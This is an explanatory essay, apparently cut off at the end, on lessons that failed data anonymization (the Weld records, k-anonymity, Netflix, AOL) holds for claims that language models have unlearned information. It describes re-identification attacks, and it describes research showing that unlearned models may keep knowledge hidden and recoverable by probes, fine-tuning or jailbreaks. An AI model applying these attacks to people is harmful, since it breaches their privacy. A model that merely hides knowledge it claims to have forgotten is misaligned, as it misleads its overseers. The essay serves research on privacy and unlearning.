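# Lessons from failed data anonymization for claims that AI models have forgotten

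## What it means to claim that information has been removed

De-identification means changing a dataset so that its records should no longer be traceable to particular people. Hospitals do it before they share admissions data with researchers, and statistical offices do it before they publish a census. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide for US agencies, describes research since the mid-1990s in which outsiders have repeatedly worked out whom records describe, even after names and similar details were deleted. For decades most data holders thought such deletion was enough.

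AI developers and researchers now make similar statements. Some report that a language model has unlearned information about weapons, and others report that nobody can read a person's gender from the numbers a model computes about that person. In both fields, a *removal claim* is a statement that nobody can obtain certain information from a dataset or model anymore.

### A table of five patients

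Take an invented clinic that wants to publish its records for research.

| Name (deleted before release) | Birth date | Postcode | Medicine | Nights in hospital | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | 14 March 1961 | 4021 | lithium | 5 | bipolar disorder |
| Tom Hale | 14 March 1961 | 4023 | salbutamol | 0 | asthma |
| Priya Nair | 2 July 1988 | 4021 | insulin | 2 | diabetes |
| Omar Said | 30 November 1975 | 4021 | salbutamol | 1 | asthma |
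| Ruth Klein | 9 May 1950 | 4023 | levodopa | 12 | Parkinson's disease |

The clinic deletes the first column and publishes the rest. Anna Berg's neighbour knows her birth date and postcode. Two rows have that birth date and three have that postcode, but only one row has both. The neighbour learns that Berg takes lithium, spent five nights in hospital and has bipolar disorder, even though the clinic deleted every name.

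A name is a *direct identifier*, an attribute that singles a person out by itself. Birth date and postcode are *quasi-identifiers*, attributes that help single a person out in combination with others. *Auxiliary information* is whatever an attacker knows from outside the released data. A *linkage attack* matches de-identified records to a second source that includes names. Here the second source was a neighbour's memory. A stranger with the membership list of a local club could run the same attack on every member at once.

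Quasi-identifiers need not look personal. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a medical dataset that lists, for each test result, the room where staff saw the patient and the time. These details don't seem to identify anyone, but someone who finds another list of rooms, times and names can use them to identify the patients. Since no publisher can know whether such a list exists, Garfinkel and colleagues recommend avoiding the word "anonymization". Lestyán, Letrone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anonymity-washing*, their term for overstating how anonymous a dataset is, that the international standards body ISO reserves "anonymization" for changes that nobody can reverse. "De-identification" is the safer term because it describes what the data holder did without implying that it worked.

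The clinic might withhold the rows and publish only averages. Suppose it reports that its five patients stayed an average of 4 nights, and that the four patients under seventy averaged 2. The five patients stayed 20 nights in total and the four younger ones stayed 8, so the one patient over seventy stayed 12. This is a small *reconstruction attack*, which works back from published statistics to individual records. A larger attack treats each published figure as an equation and solves for many records together. The figures can also come from different releases. In an example from Garfinkel and colleagues, a school reports its pupils' reading levels in October and again in November, after a single new pupil has arrived. Subtracting the October table from the November one gives the new pupil's level.

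These attacks have also become more efficient. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first version, by the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim, needed a number of queries that grew exponentially, which made it impractical for any sizeable dataset. In later versions, the number grows only polynomially. A data holder who judged the risk by the first attack would have underestimated it.

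Dropping the most sensitive column does not always help either. If the clinic publishes the rows without diagnoses but leaves in the medicine column, readers can infer that a patient who takes lithium may have bipolar disorder, because doctors prescribe lithium mainly for that disorder. *Attribute inference* is deducing a removed or unpublished fact from other facts that correlate with it. The result is only probable, but it can harm Berg nearly as much as a certain diagnosis.

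*Membership inference* means working out only whether a given person or document was in a dataset. If the clinic treats a single rare disease, being in its files reveals the diagnosis. The same attack works on trained models. Training reduces a model's prediction error on its training texts, so an unusually low error on a document is a sign that it was among them.

### What a language model stores

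A language model is a neural network and contains no table. The network is a long calculation in steps called *layers*. Text enters as lists of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own multipliers and passes the result to the next layer, and a final step turns the last result into a score for every word that could come next. Training gradually adjusts the multipliers, called *weights*, until the model predicts its training text well. After that, the weights stay the same whatever a user types, while the network computes the intermediate results, called *activations*, afresh for each input. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights again.

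Suppose a model had been trained on the clinic's table, names included. It might complete "Anna Berg takes" with "lithium", but it would contain no row to delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one training example in a model's weights. A developer can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the gold standard, but it is usually too expensive for today's largest models. This has led to interest in *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. The *forget set* is the texts or facts that the method should remove.

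Privacy and copyright were early reasons for wanting to remove information from a model, and safety is another. Models learn from enormous collections of web text, some of it useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a refusal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, see removal as the stronger protection because a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge that the weights do not contain.

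The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. A company that runs a model on its own computers can surround it with filters and correct mistakes later. Someone with a downloaded copy can switch off the filters, fine-tune the model on any data, and keep the copy indefinitely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore holds these models to a stricter standard, requiring safeguards to survive fine-tuning by an adversary. Data publishers face a similar problem. Garfinkel and colleagues warn agencies that recalling a data release is difficult if not impossible, so protection has to allow for related datasets that have not yet been published.

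### Hidden and removed knowledge

Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but answers 1949 after a developer applies an unlearning method. The same wrong answer could appear whether the developer has *removed* the correct date, so that the weights no longer store it, or only *hidden* it, so that the weights still store it but the model no longer gives it in ordinary answers.

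Deeb and Roger, whose example this is, give the distinction an exact form. Imagine a second world in which the WHO really was founded in 1949, and a model that learned from that world's texts. Now apply the same unlearning method to both models. If the method removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the resulting weights which world a model came from. The weights may differ through the randomness of training, but not because the answer differed. In symbols, let *Y* be the true answer, *θ* the weights after training and *U* the unlearning process. The process removes the fact if and only if

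*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Deeb and Roger restrict this definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough idea of what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no method could remove that kind of inference without wrecking the model. This restriction seriously limits the definition, which works well for dates and birthdays but badly for general skills, since a capable model may work out a missing piece from what it still knows. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained from scratch without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him. Even retraining from scratch, the gold standard, guarantees only that certain data had no influence on the weights, not that the model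 can't produce similar content.

Researchers cannot create the second world needed to check the definition directly, and they cannot interpret a large model's weights well enough to find the answer there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen et al., 2026) studies two-layer networks small enough for a researcher to read knowledge directly from the weights. For full-sized models, researchers need indirect evidence. In a *retraining test*, they briefly train an unlearned model on further data and measure how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. They can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations.

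In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful kind of probe that writes out an answer in words. They asked an unlearned version of Meta's Llama 2 in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model answered 2004, but a probe on layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct year, 2005. They found substantial leakage of this sort across three standard benchmarks, which is stronger evidence than a single correct answer that could be luck. They also scored their probes on questions held back from the probes' training, which matters because a probe could otherwise learn the answers itself and seem to find them in the model.

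A fact can be present in a model's activations but absent from its answer because the final step, which converts word scores into probabilities, ignores any amount added equally to every score. If the activations encode a fact in a way that raises all the scores by the same amount, the fact has no effect on the output, but a probe can still read it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the information in the output can be zero while the information in the activations is arbitrarily large. Because the information in the output depends on the final step and the information in the activations depends on the layers before it, an unlearning method can change one without changing the other.

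A successful probe is therefore good evidence that knowledge is hidden, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger note that simple probes did poorly on some unlearned models even though jailbreaks could still extract the knowledge from them.

Researchers define removal differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and accepts that light fine-tuning may still recover some of it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reserves "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set, and ties that level to an attacker who holds the weights. If no prompt gets 1948 out of the WHO model but a short fine-tuning on other dates does, the date is erased by the first definition and merely hidden by Deeb and Roger's. The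 results differ only because the definitions assume different attackers. The more lenient definition may be adequate for a company that offers neither its weights nor a fine-tuning service, but it is inadequate for a model that anyone can download.

### Four questions to ask of a removal claim

A removal claim is too vague to check until its maker has answered four questions.

1. What was said to be removed?
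2. From what?
3. Against an attacker with what knowledge and what access?
4. By what test?

The clinic said it had removed its patients' identities from one published table. It assumed a reader who knew nothing about the patients, and it tested the claim by checking that the name column was gone. The claim was true for that reader, but nobody had asked the third question, about who else might read the table, and Berg's neighbours already knew enough to recognise a patient in it.

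For models, the first two questions already need care. A developer who claims to have removed information may mean a document, a fact or a whole skill, and evidence that one is gone is poor evidence that another is. For example, membership inference can suggest that a document was never in the training data, but the model may have learned the same fact from another source. The information may also have been removed from the model's answers, its activations or its weights. *Concept erasure* transforms activations so that a specified class of probes can no longer read a chosen attribute from them, but this does not show that other probes would fail or that the information is gone from the weights.

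An attacker's access runs from *black-box*, where the attacker can only send queries, to *white-box*, where the attacker also has the model's design and weights. The attacker's own knowledge is a separate factor. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that a user can put removed knowledge back through the prompt if the model is good at learning from prompts. Removing a textbook's content from a model may therefore hardly hinder an attacker who already has the textbook.

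Finally, the test has to match what the attacker can do. Direct questions and scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, show how often ordinary users who only ask questions will come across the forgotten material. Neither measures what someone can recover by fine-tuning the model. In a few settings, a proof can replace part of the testing. For example, *differential privacy* sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result.

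Data holders have been claiming to remove information for longer than AI developers have, and researchers have documented in detail how those claims failed. The central question is how far that record applies to models. Developers who say that a model has forgotten something may be making the same mistake, or a model's weights may differ so much from a table of patient records that removal fails, and perhaps succeeds, in different ways.

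## Massachusetts hospital records and the rule of k-anonymity

In the mid-1990s, the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, held medical data on about 135,000 employees and family members. The commission deleted the names, gave a copy of the data to researchers and sold another to industry. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) quotes law professor Paul Ohm's account that Weld, then governor, assured the public that deleting identifiers had protected patients' privacy. The data still included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code.

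Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, bought the voter list for Cambridge, the city where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. It came on two diskettes and gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes how these attributes narrowed the list to one name:

1. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date.
2. Three of the six were men.
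3. Only one of the three men, Weld himself, lived in his postcode.

The attacker searched the hospital data for the same birth date, sex and postcode and found Weld's diagnoses, procedures and medication. This was a linkage attack like the one on Anna Berg, except that it used a public list instead of a neighbour's memory.

### How many people are unique

Sweeney (2000) used 1990 US census data in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* to estimate that the same three attributes (ZIP code, sex and full birth date) were likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

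Her counting rule was crude. People aged 19 to 24 have 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex. If a postcode had at most 4,380 residents of that age, Sweeney counted all of them as likely unique, and if it had more, she counted none. But people do not spread out neatly, one to a combination. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, instead assumed that births fall at random across the days of the year and calculated how many people would have a combination to themselves. With *n* people and *N* equally likely combinations, the expected share is

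(1 − 1/*N*)^(*n* − 1).

For 4,000 people and 4,380 combinations, this gives about 40%, where Sweeney's rule gives 100%.

Golle found that 61% of Americans were unique in 1990 and 63% in 2000. He could not explain why Sweeney's figure was higher, at 87%, because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected the 1990 postcode data. The counting rule probably explains much of the difference. Even at Golle's lower figures, anyone with a complete list of the population could re-identify most Americans after their names were deleted.

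### What the voter list could not prove

No one had such a list for Cambridge. Barth-Jones points out that the city had about 99,000 residents, but the voter list had only 54,805 names. A man missing from the voter list could have shared Weld's birth date and postcode, and the hospital record could have been his. Barth-Jones estimates from census counts of men of Weld's age in the postcode that the match had only a 62 to 66% chance of being correct.

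That is probably too low, because the calculation includes all 150 to 175 men of Weld's age, even though the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. If about 35% of these men were unregistered, which is Barth-Jones's estimate for the city's adults, the chance that an unlisted man shared Weld's details falls to roughly 15%. Still, the basic objection is right that a person can be unique in a list without being unique in the population.

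News reports made the match reliable. On 18 May 1996 Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony. Newspapers named the hospital and reported that he went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could have looked for that stay in the data without the voter list. Barth-Jones concludes that Weld was an unusually easy target, since an attacker would rarely know that an ordinary person was a state employee who had recently been in hospital.

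Strangers rarely know this, but neighbours, colleagues and employers often do. The objection therefore makes the case less alarming as evidence of mass re-identification. But it makes the case more worrying for data holders, who might have thought to check voter lists but could hardly have checked every newspaper. Barth-Jones also accepts that full birth dates and postcodes put too many people at risk, and credits the case with shaping the privacy rules under HIPAA, the US health insurance law.

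Sweeney later tried the method on people who were not famous. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project had given their postcode, birth date and sex, and that her team named 241 of them. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as matches. Some of the names came from documents that volunteers had attached to their profiles, so the result overstates how well the three attributes alone identify people. But it suggests that incomplete public records can still produce many correct matches.

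### Hiding each person in a group

Less precise data would have made Sweeney's attack much harder. Golle found that only 0.2% of Americans have a unique combination of postcode, sex and year of birth, without the day and month. In 1998 Sweeney and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati proposed a rule for how imprecise a table should be. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least *k* rows. Data holders achieve this by replacing exact values with broader ones (*generalisation*) or by deleting values and rows that stand out.

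Suppose the invented clinic now has six patients, including Anna Berg and Omar Said, and chooses *k* = 3. It withholds the first two columns below and publishes the other three.

| Birth date (withheld) | Postcode (withheld) | Birth years | Postcode area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1961 (Berg) | 4021 | 1960–69 | 402* | bipolar disorder |
| 2 June 1964 | 4023 | 1960–69 | 402* | bipolar disorder |
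| 19 October 1967 | 4021 | 1960–69 | 402* | bipolar disorder |
| 30 November 1975 (Said) | 4021 | 1970–79 | 402* | asthma |
| 8 January 1972 | 4023 | 1970–79 | 402* | diabetes |
| 21 April 1978 | 4023 | 1970–79 | 402* | epilepsy |

Berg's neighbour, who knows her birth date and postcode, now finds three matching rows instead of one and cannot tell which is hers.

This protection depends on the data holder identifying all the quasi-identifiers. Sweeney states this assumption and admits that a data holder cannot always know what each recipient knows. She also writes that the work "seeks to primarily protect against known attacks".

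### Three rows with one diagnosis

All three rows contain the same diagnosis, so the neighbour learns Berg's diagnosis without knowing which row is Berg's. Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues call this the *homogeneity attack* in *ℓ-Diversity*. It works because *k*-anonymity requires each group to have at least *k* rows but doesn't require the diagnoses in those rows to differ.

Such groups can arise by chance. If 60,000 records with three equally common diagnoses are divided at random into 12,000 groups of five, the chance that all five people in a group have the same diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 groups would therefore expose the diagnoses of some 740 people. Real data can be worse. Machanavajjhala and colleagues made three 3-anonymous versions of sales records from the retailer Lands' End, generalising no more than necessary. In two of the versions, the attack revealed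 the cost, which was the sensitive value, for more than 1,000 records. The affected groups had more than 100 members on average, so a larger *k* might not have helped.

Someone with background knowledge can sometimes infer a patient's diagnosis even when the diagnoses in a group differ. In another of their examples, an attacker knows that a Japanese patient is in a group where everyone has either heart disease or a viral infection. Since heart disease is rare in Japan, the attacker concludes that she probably has the infection.

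To fix this, Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed *ℓ-diversity*, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In one version, the entropy of the values in a group, −Σ *p* log *p*, must be at least log ℓ, where *p* is the share of the group with each value. The clinic's patients from the 1970s have three equally common diagnoses, which give an entropy of exactly log 3, so the group is 3-diverse. To learn a patient's diagnosis, an attacker must rule out at least ℓ − 1 values. Someone who knows that Said has neither diabetes nor epilepsy can still work out Said's diagnosis, and Machanavajjhala and colleagues concede that no publisher can guard against unlimited background knowledge.

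### Different diagnoses that still give someone away

Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, showed that diverse groups can leak information about their members even to someone without such special knowledge. Suppose 1% of the people in a table have tested positive for a virus. A group that is half positive and half negative is as diverse as possible with two values, but publishing it raises each member's apparent risk from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positives and one negative has the same entropy as one with 49 negatives and one positive, but members of the first appear to have a 98% chance of infection, compared with 2% in the second.

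The values in a group can also differ but be too similar to protect the patient. A group with one case each of gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but anyone who finds a neighbour in it learns that the neighbour has a stomach disease.

Li and colleagues therefore proposed *t-closeness*, which requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to lie within a distance *t* of the distribution in the whole table. They measure distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if moving piles of earth. This takes account of how similar the values are. In their example, nine people earn 3,000, 4,000 and so on up to 11,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, a group with the three lowest salaries is 0.375 from the whole table, while a group with 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 is only about 0.17 away. Both groups contain three different salaries, but the first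 reveals much more about its members.

This protection makes the data less useful to medical researchers, who often want to know whether a disease is more common in some places or age groups than in others. A small *t* hides those differences. Li and colleagues accept this because the same differences let an attacker learn about individuals. They also treat the distribution in the whole table as public, arguing that any useful release would reveal it.

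### Two safe tables that are unsafe together

All three rules apply to one table at a time. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) considered what happens when two organisations publish data about some of the same people. In their example, Alice's employer knows her age, her postcode and that she visited two hospitals. One hospital's table is 4-anonymous, and the patients in her group have AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection. The other hospital's table is 6-anonymous, and the patients in her group have AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis.

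Ganta and colleagues tested this *composition attack* on two census datasets, treating people's occupations as the secret. From each dataset they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymised each sample separately with *k* = 5. The attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the possibilities to four occupations or fewer for more than 60% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 95% in the second. These figures assume that the attacker can always find a person's group. For one anonymisation method, an attacker using a simple rule of thumb would find the right group only about 70% of the time.

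Tables that satisfied ℓ-diversity or t-closeness leaked less, but still considerably, because two diverse lists may have only one value in common. These tables were also much less precise. In one dataset with *k* = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 when Ganta and colleagues added ℓ-diversity, and to nearly 1,300 with t-closeness.

Sweeney had already warned that two releases of the same data could undo each other's protection, and advised data holders to assume that an attacker has their earlier releases. But a hospital cannot account for a table that another hospital will publish next year. Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the three rules, because the designers had not intended them for independent releases. That may be fair to the designers, but the rules still leave Alice unprotected. Ganta and colleagues also prove that differential privacy, which limits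 each person's influence on the results, withstands such attacks.

### What the generalisation itself reveals

After attacks on data from Netflix and others, critics argued that nobody could reliably separate quasi-identifiers from harmless attributes, and defenders replied that experts could. A more cautious option was to treat every attribute, including diagnosis, as a quasi-identifier. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness then become the same as k-anonymity, and the earlier attacks on k-anonymity fail. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) showed that even this may not be enough.

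Cohen's *downcoding* attack recovers detail hidden by generalisation. It works because data holders try not to hide more than they must. For example, the clinic's table gives the postcode area of the three patients born in the 1960s as 402*. If all three had lived in 4021, the clinic could have published 4021 in full and the rows would still have matched. A reader who knows that the clinic generalises only when necessary can infer that they do not all share a postcode. This reveals little by itself, but with many attributes such inferences add up.

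Cohen proves that, for some datasets, the attack works against every method that generalises along fixed categories and no more than necessary. With one fairly natural kind of clustered data, an attacker can almost always narrow down three-eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the records. With a more contrived kind, the attacker can recover every attribute of every record with a probability as close to 1 as desired. These results show that k-anonymity can fail even when the data holder has listed every quasi-identifier, and that its safety depends on unstated assumptions about the data. They do not show that ordinary hospital tables are equally exposed. Cohen did not test the attack on anonymisation software, and knew of no package that guarantees the minimal generalisation the attack requires.

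Cohen also attacked a real release. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on their online platform EdX with *k* = 5, following guidance from lawyers and from professors of statistics and computer science. They had applied the rule to each course's attributes separately and to the list of courses each student took, but not to all of these together, and 33,925 students were unique on the full combination. Cohen searched LinkedIn for 135 students who were especially easy to single out and matched three, each of whom had failed to complete a course. An ethics board had forbidden contact with the students, so Cohen could only estimate that the matches were 90 to 95% likely to be correct. Three out of 135 is a low yield, but the attack took only a paid subscription and manual searching.

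### Repairing against the last attack

Each rule from k-anonymity to t-closeness was designed to stop the attack that had defeated the one before. Each also assumed limits on what an attacker might know. For k-anonymity, this was the quasi-identifiers; for ℓ-diversity, fewer than ℓ − 1 facts that rule out a diagnosis; and for t-closeness, the overall distribution of sensitive values. None of the rules accounted for an attacker who had a second hospital's table. The cycle continued after t-closeness. Researchers showed that minimal generalisation could break ℓ-diversity and proposed another rule, m-confidentiality, as a defence, but Cohen's attack defeats that too.

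A data holder cannot complete such a list, because it depends on what other people know and what they will publish later. The rules are still useful, though. Barth-Jones describes a 2011 test in which a US government team used an expensive commercial database to look for patients in about 15,000 hospital records de-identified under HIPAA. The team correctly identified two. Even with very cautious assumptions about what an intruder might know, it put the risk of re-identification below 0.22%. This is good evidence that coarser data makes Sweeney's kind of linkage much harder, but the estimate still depends on whether the team thought of everything an intruder might know.

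## The Netflix Prize ratings and sparse data

To apply k-anonymity, a data holder must first list the attributes that an outsider might know. That list is fairly short for hospital records, but nobody could have written one for the ratings that Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, published in 2006.

On 2 October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its subscribers would like. To help contestants, it released 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers from December 1999 to December 2005. Each entry gave a film, a rating from one to five stars and a date. Netflix left out names, addresses and phone numbers, but gave each subscriber a number so that contestants could tell which ratings came from the same person.

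Netflix told users on its website that "all customer identifying information has been removed". It added that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find their own records reliably, because the release covered less than a tenth of the full dataset and Netflix had altered some of the data.

Netflix altered very few of the ratings. For *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked some acquaintances for their real rating histories and found two of those histories in the release. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings in one and 5 of 229 in the other. Heavier changes would have hidden people better but spoiled the data for the contest.

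### Scoring every record against a few known ratings

Narayanan and Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas, imagined an attacker who knows a few films that someone has rated, perhaps from a chat at work. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compare the attacker's notes with every record in the release, and give a record points for each film whose rating and date are close.
2. Multiply the points for each film by 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it. Rare films then count for more than popular ones.
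3. Add up each record's points. Accept the top record only if it beats the second by at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Otherwise, report no match.

Suppose a release covers four subscribers and three films. A colleague has mentioned giving a hit comedy five stars around 1 March, its sequel three stars around 10 March and a documentary four stars around 20 March. In a simplified scoring, a film earns a subscriber's record one point if the rating matches the colleague's and the date is within 14 days of the one mentioned, and zero otherwise. Each film's weight is 1 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. All four rated the comedy and the sequel, so each has a weight of 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5. Only two rated the documentary, so its weight is 1/log₂ 2 = 1.

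| Subscriber | Comedy (weight 0.5) | Sequel (weight 0.5) | Documentary (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5 stars, 3 March | 3 stars, 12 June | not rated | 0.5 |
| 102 | 5 stars, 28 February | 2 stars, 9 March | 4 stars, 22 March | 1.5 |
| 103 | 4 stars, 2 September | 3 stars, 11 March | not rated | 0.5 |
| 104 | 1 star, 6 July | 1 star, 8 July | 2 stars, 5 May | 0 |

Subscriber 102 scores highest even though the attacker has the sequel's rating wrong. The lead over second place is 1 point, or about 1.8 standard deviations, so the algorithm accepts the match. If all three films had counted equally, the lead would have been only 1.4 standard deviations, which is too small. If Netflix had left subscriber 102 out of the release, 101 and 103 would have tied and the algorithm would have reported no match. Publishing only a sample therefore protected people less than Netflix had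 suggested, because an attacker could usually tell whether a particular person was in it.

The version for the real data gives partial credit for near misses:

score = Σ (1/log *n*) × (e^(−|difference in stars|/1.5) + e^(−|difference in days|/30)).

A rating that is one star out earns 0.51 instead of 1, and a date that is two weeks out earns 0.63. (The published formula lacks the minus signs and absolute values, but closer ratings would not reliably score higher without them.)

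### How few ratings are enough

To test the attack, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few ratings from a subscriber's record, added errors and tried to find the record again. With eight ratings, of which two could be completely wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, they could single out 99% of records. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were within three days. For the other 32%, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits of information, enough to pick one of eight equally likely records. Without any ratings, the attacker would have needed 19 bits.

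Dates helped a great deal, but the attack could work without them. An attacker who had information about eight of a subscriber's films outside the 500 most rated, and was right about six, could identify 84% of subscribers. Such films were common in subscribers' records, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten of them.

These percentages apply to people whose records are in the release and whose tastes the attacker already partly knows. To test whether public information could supply that knowledge, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their own names. They used only about 50 users because the site's terms restricted automated collection. For two of those users, the best-matching Netflix record beat the second-best by 28 and 15 standard deviations. The gap was no more than 2 for nearly all the others.

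Nobody confirmed the two matches, because the researchers had no list of the subscribers' identities. Such large leads make a coincidence very unlikely, but the test shows little about how many IMDb users an attacker could find. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), puts the released share of subscribers at about an eighth. Even if all 50 IMDb users had subscribed to Netflix, only about six of them would have been in the data on average. The small number of matches is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion of an editor at the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007) that the method might expose only an "extreme few". The editor's objection also does not apply to a manager who wants to look up one employee after a conversation about films.

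One of the matched users had rated films about Noam Chomsky and Jesus, and films with gay themes, none of which were in that person's public ratings. Viewing habits are weak evidence of anyone's politics, religion or sexuality, but many people would still not want an employer to see what they watch.

### Why no column is harmless

The attack works because the ratings are *sparse*. Each subscriber has rated only a small fraction of the available films, and hardly any two have rated the same ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured how similar two subscribers were by dividing the number of films both had rated by the number that either had rated. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other subscriber in the release had a similarity above 0.5.

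A short calculation shows how quickly a few facts add up. Suppose every other record agrees with a subscriber's record on fewer than half of that subscriber's films. If the attacker knows *m* of these films, chosen at random, a given wrong record agrees on all of them with a probability below (1/2)^*m*. With *N* records, the chance that any wrong record fits is therefore below

*N* × (1/2)^*m*.

For the 480,189 Netflix records, 26 films bring this below 1%. A release ten times as large would need only three or four more, so adding records gives little extra protection. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic about the attacker's chances. In practice, far fewer films were enough, because many films are rare and the dates further narrow the possible matches.

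Hundreds of subscribers have usually given a film the same rating, so no single film is a quasi-identifier in the way that a birth date is. Only a combination of ratings is unique, and which films belong in it depends on what the attacker knows. One subscriber may chat openly about a film that another would be embarrassed to have watched. The film's column then helps identify the first person and contains the second person's secret, so Netflix could not have sorted its columns into identifying and harmless ones.

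The usual remedies would not have helped much either. Publishing ratings for only the most popular films would have left out most of the data, because the less popular films together make up most of the ratings. Replacing exact ratings with "liked" and "disliked" would have done little, because for most subscribers the list of films alone is about as revealing as the ratings. Another researcher, Matthew Wright, suggested withholding the film titles. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought this would make the attack harder but not impossible, and did not know how much it would hurt the contest.

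### The cancelled contest and the AOL searches

Netflix learned of the problem early. In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), Narayanan and Shmatikov recalled that they had published a first draft of their paper two weeks after the ratings were released, and had assumed that Netflix would protect people better in any second release. Yet in August 2009 Netflix announced another contest, with even more detailed data. According to *Broken Promises of Privacy* (Ohm, 2010), the new data would have included subscribers' ages, genders and postcodes, which are similar to the attributes Sweeney had used to identify Governor Weld.

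In December 2009 four plaintiffs sued Netflix over the first release, partly under the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law against disclosing people's video rentals. In their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, they said the ratings had become "a permanent public record on the Internet". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had also raised concerns. In March 2010 Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the contest, so no court ruled on whether it had broken the law. The FTC closed its inquiry without making a finding either way (Mithal, 2010). Netflix had promised the agency that it would give any future dataset only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use. This precaution was sensible, but it could not protect the 480,189 subscribers whose ratings Netflix had released more than three years earlier.

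AOL, an internet company, had made a similar mistake two months before Netflix. In the summer of 2006 it published about 21 million web searches from 657,426 accounts, with a number in place of each username. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) used one user's searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people called Arnold to identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow who lived there. Arnold confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also looked up hand tremors and bipolar disorder for friends, so someone who identified her correctly could still have drawn the wrong conclusion about her health. AOL took the files down within days and apologised, but by then people had copied the data to a file-sharing network and built websites for searching it, according to *Public Comments* (2006), a World Privacy Forum complaint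 to the FTC.

### Matching accounts with language models

The reporters had to read Arnold's searches themselves because the Netflix algorithm works only on structured data, not free text. For years, the need to read text by hand protected people who wrote online under a pseudonym, since an investigator might be able to identify them but rarely had a reason to spend hours doing so.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this work instead. They kept the outline of the Netflix attack but used language models in each step.

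| Step | Netflix attack | Language-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Describe each person | Use the published columns | Summarise the person's posts, including jobs, places, interests and chance remarks |
| Search | Add up weighted similarities | Turn each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find the closest lists |
| Choose | Take the highest score | Have one model pick from the closest candidates and, in some tests, a stronger model check the choice |
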